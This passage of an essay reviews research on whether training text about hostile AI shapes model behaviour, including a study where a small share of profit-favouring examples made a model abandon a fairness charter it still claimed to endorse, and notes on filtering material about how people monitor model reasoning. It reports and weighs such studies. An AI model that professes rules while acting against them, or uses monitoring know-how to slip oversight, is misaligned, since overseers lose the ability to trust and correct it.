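*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such effects to be fragile. The researchers gave models of up to 110 billion parameters an invented job, choosing ships for trading runs. Before the main task training, some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximize profit. The researchers then trained them on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time.

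Then the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit. The same model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, though it still endorsed the charter when asked. Those few direct examples had outweighed 190 million tokens of earlier training text. Baines and colleagues didn't test text about hostile AI, but if their result carries over, later training could undo much of the harm from frightening stories and much of the good from reassuring ones. The two studies are compatible, because earlier training text may matter most in situations that later training doesn't cover, and Tice and colleagues' later training mostly concerned other dangers.

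These results give only weak support for filtering out text about hostile AI. Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Many of the helpful documents describe an AI that considers a harmful act and decides against it, so a strict filter might also remove the most useful text. Tice and colleagues still see a case for removing particular material, such as detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's reasoning. They didn't test nanotechnology stories separately, and such stories were at most a tiny part of what their filter removed.

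The argument that writers should keep quiet is even weaker. The invented documents about bad AIs came to about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly as much text as 400,000 essays of 10,000 words. They raised the rate of bad choices by six points on one set of scenarios and not at all on the other. A single essay like *AGI Ruin* is negligible by comparison, even if many people quote it. Developers worried about what a model learns from it can leave it out of the training data, and people can still read and argue about it.
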